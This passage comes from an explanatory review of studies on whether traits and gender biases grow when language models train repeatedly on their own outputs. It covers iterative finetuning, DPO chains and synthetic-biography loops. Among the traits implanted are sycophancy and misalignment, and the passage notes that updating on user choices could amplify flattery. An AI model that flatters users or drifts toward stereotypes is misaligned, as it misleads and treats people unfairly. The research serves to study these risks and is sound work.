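In these owl chains, the data contained no trace of the trait that a reader could see. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, let the trait appear openly in the text. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They implanted seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and emotional tone
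- superstitious optimism about luck
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- misalignment
- pessimism about Nvidia's stock

Each model then answered questions about personal problems, and the next model learned from these answers. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its initial level from the fourth round on.

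When Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round, most traits held steady or faded. Bliss lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing, provided there was enough data. The belief in luck grew in a chain that began with 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. They repeated the 24-example chain ten times with different random seeds, and the growth never recurred. The growth in sycophancy recurred in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the first model.

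They also trained models on free-form documents instead of answers, which is closer to how a model learns from the web. Only 12 of 270 such chains amplified a trait, and the writing usually got worse as the trait grew. A model in one of those 12 chains ended up producing almost nothing but emojis.

With 250 or 1,000 examples per round, bliss remained roughly constant, while smaller samples often made traits fade. These results are the main challenge to the idea that any bias in a training loop will keep growing. They also fit the Bayesian theory's prediction that more data per round slows the return to the prior without reversing it.

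However, the results don't refute Ren and colleagues' theory, which concerns biases a model already has. The original Qwen model wasn't mystical, so bliss should fade if the model is pulled toward its own dispositions. A fairer test would track a behavior the original model already shows too often. Roe and colleagues cite one such case, in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on its own articles.

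DPO gave a different result. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each model also started from its predecessor's weights, the belief in luck and the blissful tone grew in many chains, sometimes to an extreme. Starting each round from the original model instead mostly prevented this, with one exception, where the growth stopped after the second round.

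Restarting each round from the original model can make a drifted trait shrink instead of grow. Suppose a trait is 10 points above its original level, and each round of training adds 30% of the current difference to the starting model's level. If each round continues from the previous round's weights, the difference grows to 13, then 16.9, and reaches 37 after five rounds. With restarts, it falls to 3 and then 0.9.

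The DPO chains don't show a drift toward the model's own preferences, because the training explicitly rewarded each model for being unlike the original. A company that keeps updating the same model on its users' choices could amplify flattery in this way, much as users' choices made the drug summaries more confident.

### Gender bias from three starting points

Ordinary models already have gender stereotypes, so studying these comes closer to the test that Roe's implanted traits can't provide. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) report in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* that Gemma-2-2b-it approaches its own level of bias whatever the starting level. They began with 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had the model write five new instructions from each. They repeated this for three generations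 without training any weights, so the experiment is a chain of texts and not distillation.

Their main measure was the share of instructions that were much closer in meaning to typically male or typically female jobs:

| Starting level | At the start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
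| High | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 |

The low chain rose and the others fell, as expected if chains are pulled toward an attractor from both sides. Perez and colleagues' straight-line method gives a slope of 0.48 and an attractor at 0.12, which agrees with the equilibrium of 0.11 to 0.13 that Kattamuri and colleagues propose. But the chains had covered only about half the distance to the attractor, and the high chain was still at 0.203.

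The rise in the low chain is the most important result, because the falling scores could simply mean that fewer instructions were about nurses and engineers. Yet the total rise was only 0.029, equivalent to one or two of the 50 original instructions. The other measures don't show convergence to the same level either. A count of stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the low chain and from 0.467 to 0.579 in the medium one, and hardly changed in the high one. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on each chain's results, the chain with the lowest initial bias produced the most biased classifier. The researchers didn't measure Gemma's default separately, so these results are at most a hint of drift toward it.

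### Gender bias in a training loop

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. They mainly measured how much the model's ability to recognize a person's profession differed between men and women.

This gap was 13.2 after training on the human text. The later results depended on how the model wrote the biographies and whether it kept its weights from round to round:

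| Weights | Prompt for each biography | Largest gap | Gap after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | First 30 tokens of a real biography | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Carried over | Three complete examples | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Restarted each round | First 30 tokens of a real biography | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted each round | Three complete examples | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap grew in all four conditions, at least at first. Existing stereotypes became stronger, so the model got relatively better at recognizing female nurses and male professors. This is consistent with amplification of existing associations.

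All four chains started from the same model, so they don't test the effect of different starting points. The original Qwen model had a gap of 10.3 before it saw any of the biographies, so the chains were moving away from its initial level.

By the time the gap returned to 13.5 in one condition, the model's score on a general multiple-choice test had fallen from 42% to 25%, no better than guessing, so the return isn't a recovery. A model that has lost most of its abilities may treat men and women alike because it recognizes neither group's professions well. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before model collapse becomes visible. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in every condition while the test score barely changed.

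Small models like these are useful because researchers can afford to train them many times, from many starting points. Researchers could next combine the two designs by training several copies of Qwen on biographies with weak, ordinary and reversed stereotypes, then letting each copy learn from its own output. If the copies ended with similar stereotypes and could still pass the general test, that would be good evidence of a shared pull. We still wouldn't know how fast a much larger model would change, or at what level its stereotypes would settle.
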